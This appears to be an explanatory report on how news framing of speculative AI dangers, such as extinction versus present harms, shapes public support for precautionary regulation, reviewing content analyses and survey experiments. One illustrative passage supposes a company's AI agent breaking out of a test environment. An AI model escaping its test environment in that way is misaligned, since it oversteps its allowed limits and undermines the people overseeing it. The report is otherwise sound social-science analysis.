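# How news framing of speculative AI dangers shapes public support for precaution

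## How a news story can change what people think about a risk

News framing is how journalists select and emphasize parts of an issue. When they cover the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), they choose which dangers to describe, how soon to suggest those dangers could occur, and whom to quote. Some reports focus on current harms, such as fraud or biased decisions. Others describe possible future catastrophes, including human extinction, and others emphasize that such worries concern machines nobody has built yet. Most readers have little direct knowledge of the technology, so these choices can affect what they fear and what they want governments to do.

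Polls alone cannot show how large that effect is. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too quickly. That result does not show whether the news produced the opinion, because people who follow AI news closely also differ from other people in age, education and interest. Researchers therefore also use content analysis, in which they code a large body of news texts to count topics, frames or tone, and experiments, in which they decide what people read and compare their answers afterwards.

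### Agenda-setting, framing and priming

Communication scholars distinguish three effects that news can have on its audience. The first, agenda-setting, is that more frequent and prominent coverage of an issue makes people think it is more important. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, explain this through memory. People more easily recall an issue that has recently held their attention, and they give more weight to what they recall easily. The content of the stories matters little. If a newspaper puts AI on its front page every day for a month, more of its readers should come to count AI among the country's main problems, even if half the stories are positive. Several studies cited in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news about AI has increased sharply in recent years, which could produce this effect.

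Framing affects how people think about an issue once they are thinking about it. A frame is the selection and emphasis in a message that makes some considerations weigh more than others. Suppose a company admits that one of its AI agents, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke out of a test environment. One reporter writes about the customers whose data the agent could have reached. Another interviews scientists who fear that people will one day lose control of such systems. A third quotes an engineer who says today's agents are too limited to do serious damage. All three stories may be accurate, but each gives readers a different reason to care or to stop caring. The third story uses "not yet" framing, which presents a danger as distant, hypothetical or beyond what today's systems can do. Psychologists use the broader term temporal framing for presenting the same event as nearer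 or further away in time.

Scheufele and Tewksbury describe framing as a way of connecting ideas. A story that links tax rates to unemployment can lead readers to judge taxes by their effect on jobs. In the same way, a story that links a software fault to the loss of human control can lead readers to judge AI by whether people can still switch it off. The link only works if readers already know the idea or the story supplies it. Scheufele and Tewksbury also suspect that framing requires more attention from readers than agenda-setting does. A headline glimpsed on a phone might make AI seem important without changing anyone's view of it.

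A frame is also different from a position for or against AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a public accountability frame, which a writer could use to justify either funding AI research for national security or banning government use of facial recognition. Two frames with a clearer slant have dominated the debate. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) summarized each in a sentence for an experiment. The "social progress" sentence credited AI with making people safer and improving lives, and the "Pandora's box" sentence warned that it "could spell the end of humanity".

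Priming is a change in the standards people use to judge something, and researchers mostly study it in judgments of politicians. After weeks of reading about AI, a voter may judge a government by how it handles AI rather than by prices. In the October 2026 poll, Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI, so a campaign that kept AI in voters' minds could lead them to judge both parties on a weak point.

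These effects are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Some scholars treat framing as a more specific form of agenda-setting, and Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar argue that the concept of framing has broadened until it overlaps with priming, agenda-setting and persuasion. This problem affects much research on AI news. An experiment that compares an article about extinction with one about biased hiring software tests the effects of information and emphasis together, because the articles contain different claims.

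Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, edited published articles about AI into two versions each, one that described AI in human terms and one that didn't, while keeping the substance the same. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views. A separate group read three articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms, which the researchers called the "Doomsday" packet, and their views shifted substantially. That group had only 97 members, but the contrast suggests that an article's claims affect readers' views more than its vocabulary does, at least after a single sitting.

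### Existential risk, present harms and precaution

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of human control. Present harms, which some studies call immediate risks, are the damage that AI is already doing, or that many people believe it is doing, such as bias, misinformation, fraud, job loss and harm to children. The two categories can overlap, and some present harms are partly predictions. Most lists include large-scale job loss, for example, although much of it is still a forecast. Existential risk is speculative in the sense that the case for it rests on argument and prediction, since there can be no record of past human extinctions, but the danger may still be real.

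Commentators have argued over whether AI's existential risks or its present harms deserve the attention. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". That demand rests on the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces concern about present harms or action on them.

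Precaution means restricting or delaying a technology before anyone has proved its harms, because those harms could be serious or irreversible. The best-known statement of the idea is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments agreed that when environmental damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of "full scientific certainty" should not be a reason to put off cost-effective protection. This commitment is fairly modest, because it rules out only one reason for inaction and leaves plenty of room to argue about which measures are cost-effective. A stronger version of the principle bars developers from releasing a product until they have shown that it is safe. Politicians and industry disagree about how far AI law should follow either version.

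Researchers can measure support for precaution by asking people how far they agree with a statement such as "Companies should not release more powerful AI systems until independent experts have tested them." The result depends heavily on how strong a measure the statement proposes. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. When the same pollsters offered four options for the pace of AI, only 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while 47% preferred to slow down. Part of the gap comes from the format, since the question about pace offered several alternatives. Still, either 86% or 30% could appear in a headline as "public support for precaution". A CBS News poll from the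 same month, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. For example, a researcher might recruit 1,000 adults and randomly assign half of them to read a short news story in which scientists warn that future AI could escape human control. The other half, the control group, would read a story of the same length about a new bridge. Everyone would then rate the statement "The government should slow down the development of AI" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

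Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, earlier worries about AI and every other trait, measured or not. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the story is the likely cause.

Suppose people who read the warning average 5.1 and the control group averages 4.8. The difference, 0.3 points, is the coefficient, which researchers write as b or β. It is an average, since no individual can move by 0.3 on a scale of whole numbers. Perhaps three readers in ten moved up one point, or one in ten moved up three. Researchers often judge the size of the coefficient by comparing it with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. If the standard deviation here is 1.6, the story moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call a small effect.

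Another thousand people would have produced a slightly different number. Researchers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in 95 out of 100 repetitions. In the invented example, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. It excludes zero, so the researcher would call the effect statistically significant. With only 200 participants, the same difference of 0.3 would have an interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, and the researcher could not rule out that the story had no effect.

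Luck can also mislead researchers who test many hypotheses. Preregistration partly solves this. Researchers file a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, so they cannot present a lucky find as something they expected. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on AI headlines with 69 preregistered hypotheses. Even if none of the 69 effects existed, tests at the usual 5% threshold would flag about three or four of them. The paper therefore gives results adjusted for the number of tests alongside the unadjusted ones, and some effects that look solid in the unadjusted results look weaker after adjustment.

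How to interpret a headline's measured effect depends on what the control group read. Hoes and Gilardi's control group saw no headlines, so the difference between it and the group that saw headlines about extinction includes whatever effect any AI news would have had. Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about AI's present harms comes closer to isolating the effect of the kind of danger.

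Surveys without random assignment are harder to interpret. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development goes unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. But the audience had chosen to come, and people who have just listened to a speaker may answer partly to please the speaker. A before-and-after survey has no control group that could reveal either problem.

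One weakness of experiments is that participants read more carefully than ordinary news readers do. Hou and colleagues recruited 900 people online, paid them $16.50 each, and kept only the 815 who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly. Ordinary readers skim, so a single story probably affects them less. But they also see the same theme repeatedly, and Hou and colleagues leave open whether small effects build up over months.

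### Belief, worry, support and priority

Reports on public opinion often treat four different outcomes as one: believing that a danger is likely, worrying about it, supporting a policy against it, and ranking the issue high enough to act or vote on it. A person can do any one of these without doing the next. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides attitudes into what people think, feel and do, and finds that the vast majority of survey questions about AI cover only what people think.

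People who see something as a risk may think it is likely, or that it would be severe. About two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), but "moderate risk" may refer to either. Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment asked what AI was "capable" of causing, and they realised afterwards that the question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be. In later experiments they asked about the two separately.

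In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% backed the safety standards, so at least 13% of respondents wanted the standards without voicing concern about survival. They may have had fraud or jobs in mind, or they may think that any powerful industry needs rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures views of risk and regulation separately, with one 7-point scale for whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and another for whether it requires regulation.

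Salience, which is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues, differs most from all of these. At the Harvard event, 96% of respondents agreed afterwards that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, but they could agree without ranking any other issue lower. Gallup (2026) uses a harder test, in which interviewers ask "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and offer no list of answers. By the autumn of 2026, in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table, 1% of Americans gave an answer under the heading of advancing computers and technology, a category wider than AI.

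Survey experiments are poorly suited to measuring salience because asking both groups questions about AI brings it to everyone's mind, whichever story they read. They are much better at detecting whether a frame changes belief, worry or policy support, and most of the evidence on AI news concerns those effects.

That evidence is relevant to three questions: whether telling people that a danger is "not yet" here lowers their concern about it, whether coverage of existential risk reduces concern about present harms, and what either effect would mean for support for precaution. Answering the first two doesn't settle the third, because concern and policy support can change independently. A reader who learns that a danger is ten years away may decide that governments can wait to act, or that they still have time to prevent it.

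## What the news says about AI dangers, present and future

Frames can only influence people who see them, and several critics believe the public sees claims of AI doom constantly. *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) accuses the American press of spending weeks telling people that software had become aware and was about to kill everyone. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) blames AI companies, arguing that they flood public debate with possible future risks, whereas most 20th-century businesses responded to inconvenient science by sowing doubt.

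Both complaints depend on how much of the coverage is about catastrophe. Researchers who counted articles from 2022 to 2024 found existential risk in a small minority of AI news. Coverage became more negative in 2026, but the evidence for that year is thinner, and most of it stops before the autumn, when extinction became a lead story.

### How a content analysis works

Researchers begin a content analysis by choosing outlets, dates and search words, and each choice affects which stories they find. A search for "artificial intelligence" will miss a story that only mentions ChatGPT. Paywalls also affect the sample, because the software that collects articles usually can't get past them.

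The researchers then write a category scheme, a list of labels with definitions, which limits what they can find. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier study that sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", the view that people should speed up technological progress. Researchers using that scheme can report how common existential risk is, but they couldn't if it put extinction and faulty chatbots under one label.

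Next, coders apply the labels. When people do this, at least two of them label some of the same texts separately, and the researchers calculate how often they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Because human coding is slow, many researchers now have a language model label most of the texts and check its labels against a sample that people have labelled. They measure precision, the share of texts the model put in a category that belong there, and recall, the share of texts belonging in the category that the model put there. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1.

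Studies of AI news usually report prevalence, the share of articles in which a category appears. This figure depends on which articles the researchers include in the total. If 400 of 1,000 articles about AI describe some harm, and 28 of those 400 mention extinction, then extinction appears in 7% of the articles about harm but only 2.8% of all the articles. Prevalence also gives equal weight to a front-page investigation and a single sentence near the end of a business story.

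### Which dangers appeared from 2022 to 2024

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They searched GDELT, a database that tracks online news worldwide, for 41 AI-related keywords and found about 1.2 million links. They kept only links from national news outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias Fact Check had rated, which left 163,314. Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links blocked most of those, leaving a final sample of 42,853 articles.

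GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, found at least one harm from AI in 16,312 of the articles. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of these harms by hand, with an alpha of 0.97. They began with a list of risks drawn from government and company policies and added categories, including existential risk, for harms that didn't fit. GPT-4o then labelled the remaining harms.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles reporting a harm |
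|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control, AI that acts against human interests | 7.2% |
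| Environmental | Energy and water use, mining for hardware | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can describe several kinds of harm. Economic risks, which include job loss, appeared in 25.3% of the articles that report harm, more than three times the share for existential risk. Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of everything the researchers collected.

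GPT-4o made many mistakes in this task. Its average F1 score across all categories was only 0.60, so Allaham and colleagues reported just the six categories in which its recall was at least 0.7. Those mistakes are too small for existential risk to have dominated the coverage. Even if the model missed 30% of the mentions of existential risk and never applied the label wrongly, the true share would be about 10%.

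The share of articles about AI harms that mentioned existential risk varied somewhat by region and by outlets' political leaning. It reached 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East and was lowest in Africa. It was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones.

The same three researchers looked more closely at the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They used the same database and months, so this study doesn't independently confirm the larger one. GPT-4o sorted harms from 12,385 articles into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. It matched the researchers' own labels much better this time, with an F1 score of 0.90.

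Countries differed most on socioeconomic and environmental harms, which appeared in 44.6% of South African articles about harms, 37.3% of American ones and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Misuse by criminals, propagandists and other malicious actors appeared in about 38% of British and Australian articles but 31.1% of American ones. Israeli outlets reported discrimination and toxic content most often (25.9%) and Indian outlets least often (15.5%). Coverage of privacy and security didn't differ significantly between countries.

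The researchers also compared 7,893 US articles by the political leaning of the outlet. Right-leaning outlets reported malicious use in 43.1% of their articles and discrimination or toxic content in 36.1%, compared with 36.2% and 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. Right-leaning outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harms less often (25.7% compared with 36.7%). The right-leaning sample is small (roughly 460 articles).

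Outlets also made different complaints within the same category. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that rejected applicants of color. The category for safety, failures and limitations, which appeared in 20.0% of American articles, is the most relevant to existential risk, since this scheme has no separate label for it. Left-leaning outlets mostly used it to report that AI lacked capability or had weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets focused on AI that might become capable enough to cause mass harm or extinction. The 20.0% figure combines both kinds of story, which matters for "not yet" framing because stories about weak systems can make the larger danger seem remote.

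American coverage may also be more cautionary than coverage elsewhere. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used a language model to infer the moral of each of 12,924 English-language news stories from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They found a bias towards cautionary morals in the North American stories. But a cautionary story can be about cheating in schools, so this doesn't mean that North American journalists wrote mostly about catastrophe.

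### Present uses and distant futures

Allaham and colleagues counted which dangers appeared but didn't code whether journalists presented them as current or distant. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles about AI from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal on 40 variables, including whether each article focused on the past, present or future.

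About 90% of the articles focused on the present, mostly on existing products. Only five focused mainly on the future, and four of those emphasized benefits. Of all the articles, 41% compared the present with the future at some point, and most of these expected AI to improve. Five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" almost never appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticizing them as unrealistic.

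The most common criticism, made in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work very well. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight came up in 27%, and bias and inequality in 25%. Vicsek and colleagues suggest that a constant focus on present limitations can lead readers to assume that the future will look much like the present. That is plausible, but they didn't survey readers.

Vicsek and colleagues' sample runs from July 2021 to June 2022, ending five months before ChatGPT came out. AI was much less capable then, so coverage of its limitations was often simply accurate. They think doomsday coverage probably grew after ChatGPT's release.

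Older research also found a mix of hope and worry. *Method, Mind, and Morality* summarizes Fast and Horvitz's analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. In 2019 Chuan, Tsai and Cho published one of the few early studies to focus on risks in American newspapers. Roe and Perkins examined British headlines in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and found no strong political polarization. Vicsek and colleagues count this study among those suggesting that risks had become more prominent.

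### Whom reporters quote

In the Vicsek study, an article's tone was closely related to whom it quoted. The researchers noted which sources had a stake in the AI product under discussion, such as executives selling it or university scientists developing it.

| Whom the article quoted | Number of articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
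| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, so the choice of story could explain both the source and the article's positive tone. Journalists can also supply criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in The New York Times still emphasized costs, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

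Articles that cited people outside the companies were more critical. Costs dominated in 63% of the articles that cited politicians or government officials and in 56% of those that cited former company employees. Only eight of the 208 articles cited activists, and costs dominated in seven of them. So in 2021 and 2022, readers of these newspapers seldom heard from the people most likely to warn them.

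Company voices were still common in 2026. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report for the media-measurement firm CARMA, analyzed 6,006 articles from 500 major outlets in 45 markets between January and June. CEOs made up 30% of the commentators and other senior executives another 25%. Regulators made up 22%, academics 14% and unions 1%. Coverage that featured CEOs was the most positive, but in a survey for the same report, the public trusted academics more than CEOs.

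One notable exception among CEOs was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warns of catastrophic risks from AI. His share of the media attention to AI leaders rose from 4% in 2025 to about 17% in the first half of 2026, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. This gives Kayser-Bril's complaint some support, since an industry leader is a major source of warnings. But articles featuring CEOs were the most upbeat, and they should be among the gloomiest if the industry as a whole were using alarm as a strategy.

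Sources can also influence whom readers expect to deal with a danger. Lee and Park (2026), cited in Paluch's *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (2026), found that discussion of generative AI increasingly covers its social and political consequences, including who bears responsibility for ethical problems. In CARMA's 2026 sample, 35% of the coverage that assigned responsibility for AI's future pointed to governments and regulators and 32% to AI companies. When CARMA asked the public who should be most responsible when AI causes harm, only 10% chose governments and 33% chose the companies. The two measures differ, so the gap is only suggestive, but it could matter for precaution, which usually requires governments to act.

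### Measuring language about the future

None of these studies measured "not yet" framing directly. Researchers have two main tools for studying how news stories use time, and this framing would be hard to detect with either.

For *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues (2026) trained annotators to judge sentences in 458 English and German news articles. The articles covered many subjects, and most were opinion pieces. A sentence counted as temporal framing only if its reference to time helped to persuade the reader. To test this, annotators removed the reference and asked whether the sentence lost force. "The plan was announced last week and it is deeply flawed" does not count, because "last week" adds nothing to the criticism.

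Sentences that passed went into one or more of eight temporal frames:

- Primacy: something matters because it came first.
- Recency: something matters because it is the latest.
- Urgency: time is short or a threat is close.
- Temporal anchoring: a past event, such as the September 11 attacks, guides how readers see the present.
- Nostalgia: the past is a model to return to.
- Temporal contrast: then was different from now.
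- Continuity: something has lasted, or keeps happening.
- Skeptical: the future is doubtful or may turn out badly.

Urgency is roughly the opposite of "not yet", but no frame covers the claim that a danger is far off, so sentences making that claim would end up under different frames. An annotator would probably label "Experts have promised thinking machines for 60 years, and we are still waiting" as continuity. "Today's chatbots can't book a flight, and dangerous AI is decades away" might be labeled as temporal contrast, or get no label.

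The skeptical frame is the closest match, but its definition covers two opposite messages. It includes both "The machines people fear may never arrive," which casts doubt on a prediction, and "AI could one day escape human control," which warns of a bad outcome. A researcher who counted skeptical sentences in AI news would therefore be adding warnings and dismissals together.

Mahmoud and colleagues also told annotators to skip quoted and reported speech because they disagreed about whether its persuasive force belonged to the writer or the speaker. If a reporter quotes an engineer who calls fears of AI premature, the remark isn't counted. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. For the skeptical frame, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.44 in English and 0.67 in German. The best software the researchers trained to assign the frames had an F1 score of 0.44.

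The other tool is to count words. Paluch used it on 14,752 American news and magazine articles from 2018 to 2024 that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". The software compared each article with a dictionary of words that express hopeful or worried expectations and calculated what percentage of the article's words fell in each group. Paluch then converted the percentages into z-scores, which show how many standard deviations an article is above or below the average, and subtracted one from the other:

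foresight index = z(positive foresight) − z(negative foresight)

An article one standard deviation above average in hopeful words and half a standard deviation below average in worried words would score 1.5. Paluch measured the overall emotional tone of each article separately.

Tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year, while the foresight index rose by 0.026. AI news therefore became slightly more negative overall, even as its language about the future became slightly more hopeful. Left-, center- and right-leaning outlets all became more negative at a similar rate, but centrist outlets accounted for most of the rise in hopeful language. Both changes are small, each adding up to about a fifth of a standard deviation over seven years. Still, the rise in hopeful language is the opposite of what one would expect if predictions of doom had been taking over.

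Paluch's method could understate the amount of doom in the news because it excluded opinion pieces, where writers have the most freedom to speculate, and because the search phrase could miss later articles that used only terms such as "ChatGPT". Word counts also ignore context, so a dictionary that contains "threat" would normally lead the software to record a reassuring sentence such as "AI is not yet a threat" as a worried one.

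The Vicsek study's category for AI's shortcomings would probably catch more "not yet" wording than either of these tools, because its coders read whole articles. But the category is too broad, since an article can report that a chatbot makes mistakes without suggesting that a greater danger is far away. Coders would need a separate category for "not yet" framing and would have to apply it to quotations too.

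### Does doom dominate the news?

For 2021 to 2024, the studies give a fairly clear answer of no. The best evidence on later coverage comes from CARMA, which sells media analysis to companies. Sanchis found that positive articles fell from 57% of AI coverage in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while negative ones rose from 13% to 28%. Mentions of opportunities still outnumbered mentions of risks, 67% to 33%. Some of the change may come from the sample, which grew from 37 markets in 2025 to 45 in 2026.

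Sanchis's ranking of risks is the critics' best evidence. In 2025 the leading risk was AI operating "beyond meaningful human oversight", which is close to loss of control, though it could also describe an unsupervised hiring program. In 2026 cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it. CARMA also tracks 16 recurring storylines, including AI as an existential threat, but the top four in early 2026 were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race. The figures do not suggest that future risks were dominating the news when Kayser-Bril's essay appeared in April 2026.

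News coverage of AI became even more negative in the third quarter of 2026. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) reported that fear overtook excitement for the first time, by 38% to 32%, in CARMA's review of 3,481 articles from that quarter. These percentages don't show which dangers the articles covered, since a report about AI-assisted fraud can be as frightening as one about extinction.

The amount of AI news also affects how often people encounter each danger. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found that about 10% of stories in more than 1,600 English-language news outlets covered AI between January 2025 and June 2026, compared with about 2% for climate change. If existential risk still appeared in 2.8% of AI stories, as it did in the 27-country sample, it would appear in about one in 360 news stories. Someone who read 20 stories a day would see it roughly every two and a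 half weeks. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different years and outlets.

Averages like this can mislead because stories are not spread evenly and readers do not notice them all equally. In September 2026, when Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic over researchers' estimates of extinction risk, the topic moved to the top of the news. Bonilla (2026), a conservative media critic, complained in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* that two of the three main network newscasts had opened with fears of an AI apocalypse. A content analysis would count those broadcasts as two items, the same as two short articles that hardly anyone read. Bode's complaint, which was about these same weeks, describes AI news in general poorly but could be right about the most prominent news that September.

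## Does reading about AI risks raise support for precaution?

News about AI turned more negative in 2026. In experiments, people who have just read a story about AI's risks are somewhat more likely to want governments to restrict AI than people who have read nothing. Stories about its benefits lower that support by a smaller amount, or have no detectable effect. There is much less evidence on the effect of reading both kinds of story, or on whether any effect lasts beyond a few weeks.

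### Risk articles and benefit articles

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) ran the most direct test, reported in *Framing Affects Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (*Science Communication*). In May 2024 they surveyed 3,165 American adults from a commercial online panel that resembled the population in age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group then answered the questions, while the others first read one of two mock news articles, each a little over 400 words.

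The benefit article, headlined "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", described more accurate medical diagnoses, more efficient work, safer public places through facial recognition, and lessons tailored to each student. The risk article covered the same topics but warned of harms such as serious errors, unfeeling robots and more surveillance. It also warned that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers. These are mostly everyday harms, closer to what newspapers usually cover than to human extinction.

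To measure precaution, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked people how strongly they agreed that scientists need to know every problem AI could cause later on before releasing further uses of it. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, since nobody can foresee every problem, but it is easy to agree with because the statement mentions no laws or downsides. They separately asked how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's further development.

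The table gives the difference between each article group and the control group. All the answers were on 7-point scales.

| Outcome | Risk article | Benefit article |
|---|---|---|
| Expects AI to improve jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| Thinks the benefits of AI outweigh the risks | −0.67 | +0.24 |
| Supports further development of AI | −0.67 | +0.24 |
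| Thinks federal regulation is important | +0.21 | No significant change |
| Agrees with the precautionary statement | +0.31 | No significant change |
| Trusts science to solve problems | −0.22 | No significant change |

The second and third rows are identical, including their significance levels. One of them is probably a copying error, though two different questions could produce the same results. The exact numbers are in the full statistical models in the article's supplement. The problem doesn't affect the results on precaution and regulation.

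The risk article affected support for regulation less than support for precaution. The p-value for regulation (0.008) and the group sizes imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so support for regulation moved by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. Readers' expectations about AI shifted two to four times as much as their views on regulation and precaution did.

*Trust, experience, and innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), a separate survey, found that people's adherence to the precautionary principle was associated with how concerned they were about AI. Cautious people may worry more about new technology, or worry about AI may make people more cautious. The experiment shows that worry causes at least some of the caution, because the researchers chose at random who read the alarming article.

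### Why the benefit article had less effect on policy views

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen predicted that the benefit article would reduce support for regulation, but it didn't. They suggest that only the risk article affected trust in science and support for precaution because people may see AI as a project of the technology industry rather than of science, and may expect science to solve the problems that arise. They didn't test this explanation, which has little bearing on regulation.

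A simpler explanation is that the risk article gave readers a reason to want rules, while good news about AI is not an argument against caution. Someone can believe that AI will improve cancer diagnosis and still want every diagnostic system tested before it is used.

It is also possible that the benefit article had an effect too small for the study to detect. It changed readers' expectations only half as much as the risk article did. If its effect on support for regulation was also half as large, it would have been about −0.1 points. Chance alone typically moves such a difference by about 0.08 points in this study, so an effect that small would usually not be statistically significant.

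A larger experiment supports this. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Most read a fictitious politician's statement about the economic effects of automation and AI. The optimistic version promised higher productivity and new jobs, and the pessimistic one warned of job losses and worse working conditions. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene.

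In the control group, 64% wanted government action. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points, a statistically significant drop.

People who want politicians to intervene may not want precaution, because intervention could include subsidies for AI companies. Battiston and colleagues also let people choose from a list of nine policies. All three of their statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and limits on big technology companies, although the evidence for the last two was borderline. The pessimistic statement had a clearer effect on people's reasons. It raised the share of respondents who mentioned job losses when explaining their views on intervention by 12.1 percentage points compared with the control group.

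The subject of a message also affects which policies it influences. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a short text about AI and the environment or no text. The positive text described how AI could cut energy use in buildings. The negative one warned that building AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. Respondents then rated, from −100 to 100, how much they supported stricter environmental regulation of AI companies and government support for AI-enabled heating and cooling systems.

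The negative text raised support for regulation by 5.4 points, and the positive text lowered it by 4.2. The paper's abstract presents both as real effects, but the second was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and are easier to pass. On a two-sided test, the effect of the negative text would also narrowly miss significance (p ≈ 0.054).

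The positive text had the larger effect on support for subsidies, raising it by 15.4 points, while the negative text lowered it by 6.3. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the positive text was about energy efficiency in buildings, which is what the subsidies would pay for. That fits the simpler explanation for Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's result, since their benefit article gave readers reasons to use AI but apparently no reason to oppose federal rules.

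The effects of the risk messages in these three experiments are easier to compare in standard deviations. The 6.7-point rise in the three-country study is about 0.14 standard deviations. The 5.4-point rise in the environmental study is about 0.11, assuming its five groups were roughly equal in size, and the 0.21-point rise in Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's study is about 0.12. All three effects are small, and they are similar even though the texts, topics and questions were different.

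### Readers who dropped out

The groups in Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's experiment were very unequal, with 1,330 people in the control group, 829 in the benefit group and 877 in the risk group. One likely reason is that the researchers ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. They also excluded people who failed an attention check. If they assigned equal numbers to each group, they lost about 38% of the benefit group and 34% of the risk group.

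The 30-second rule mainly removed people who hadn't read the article, since finishing 400 words in 30 seconds means reading about three times as fast as most adults. But the control group had no article to skip, so it kept its impatient members. If impatient people care less about regulating AI, the article groups would seem to favor regulation more than the control group even if the articles had no effect.

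This bias could also have created part of the difference between the two articles. Suppose, for illustration, that patient people score 0.1 points higher on support for regulation. The true effect of the risk article would then be about 0.11 rather than 0.21, and a benefit article that lowered support by 0.1 would appear to have no effect. Nobody knows how large the bias was or which way it ran. Comparing the two article groups with each other would avoid most of the problem, because both went through the same filter.

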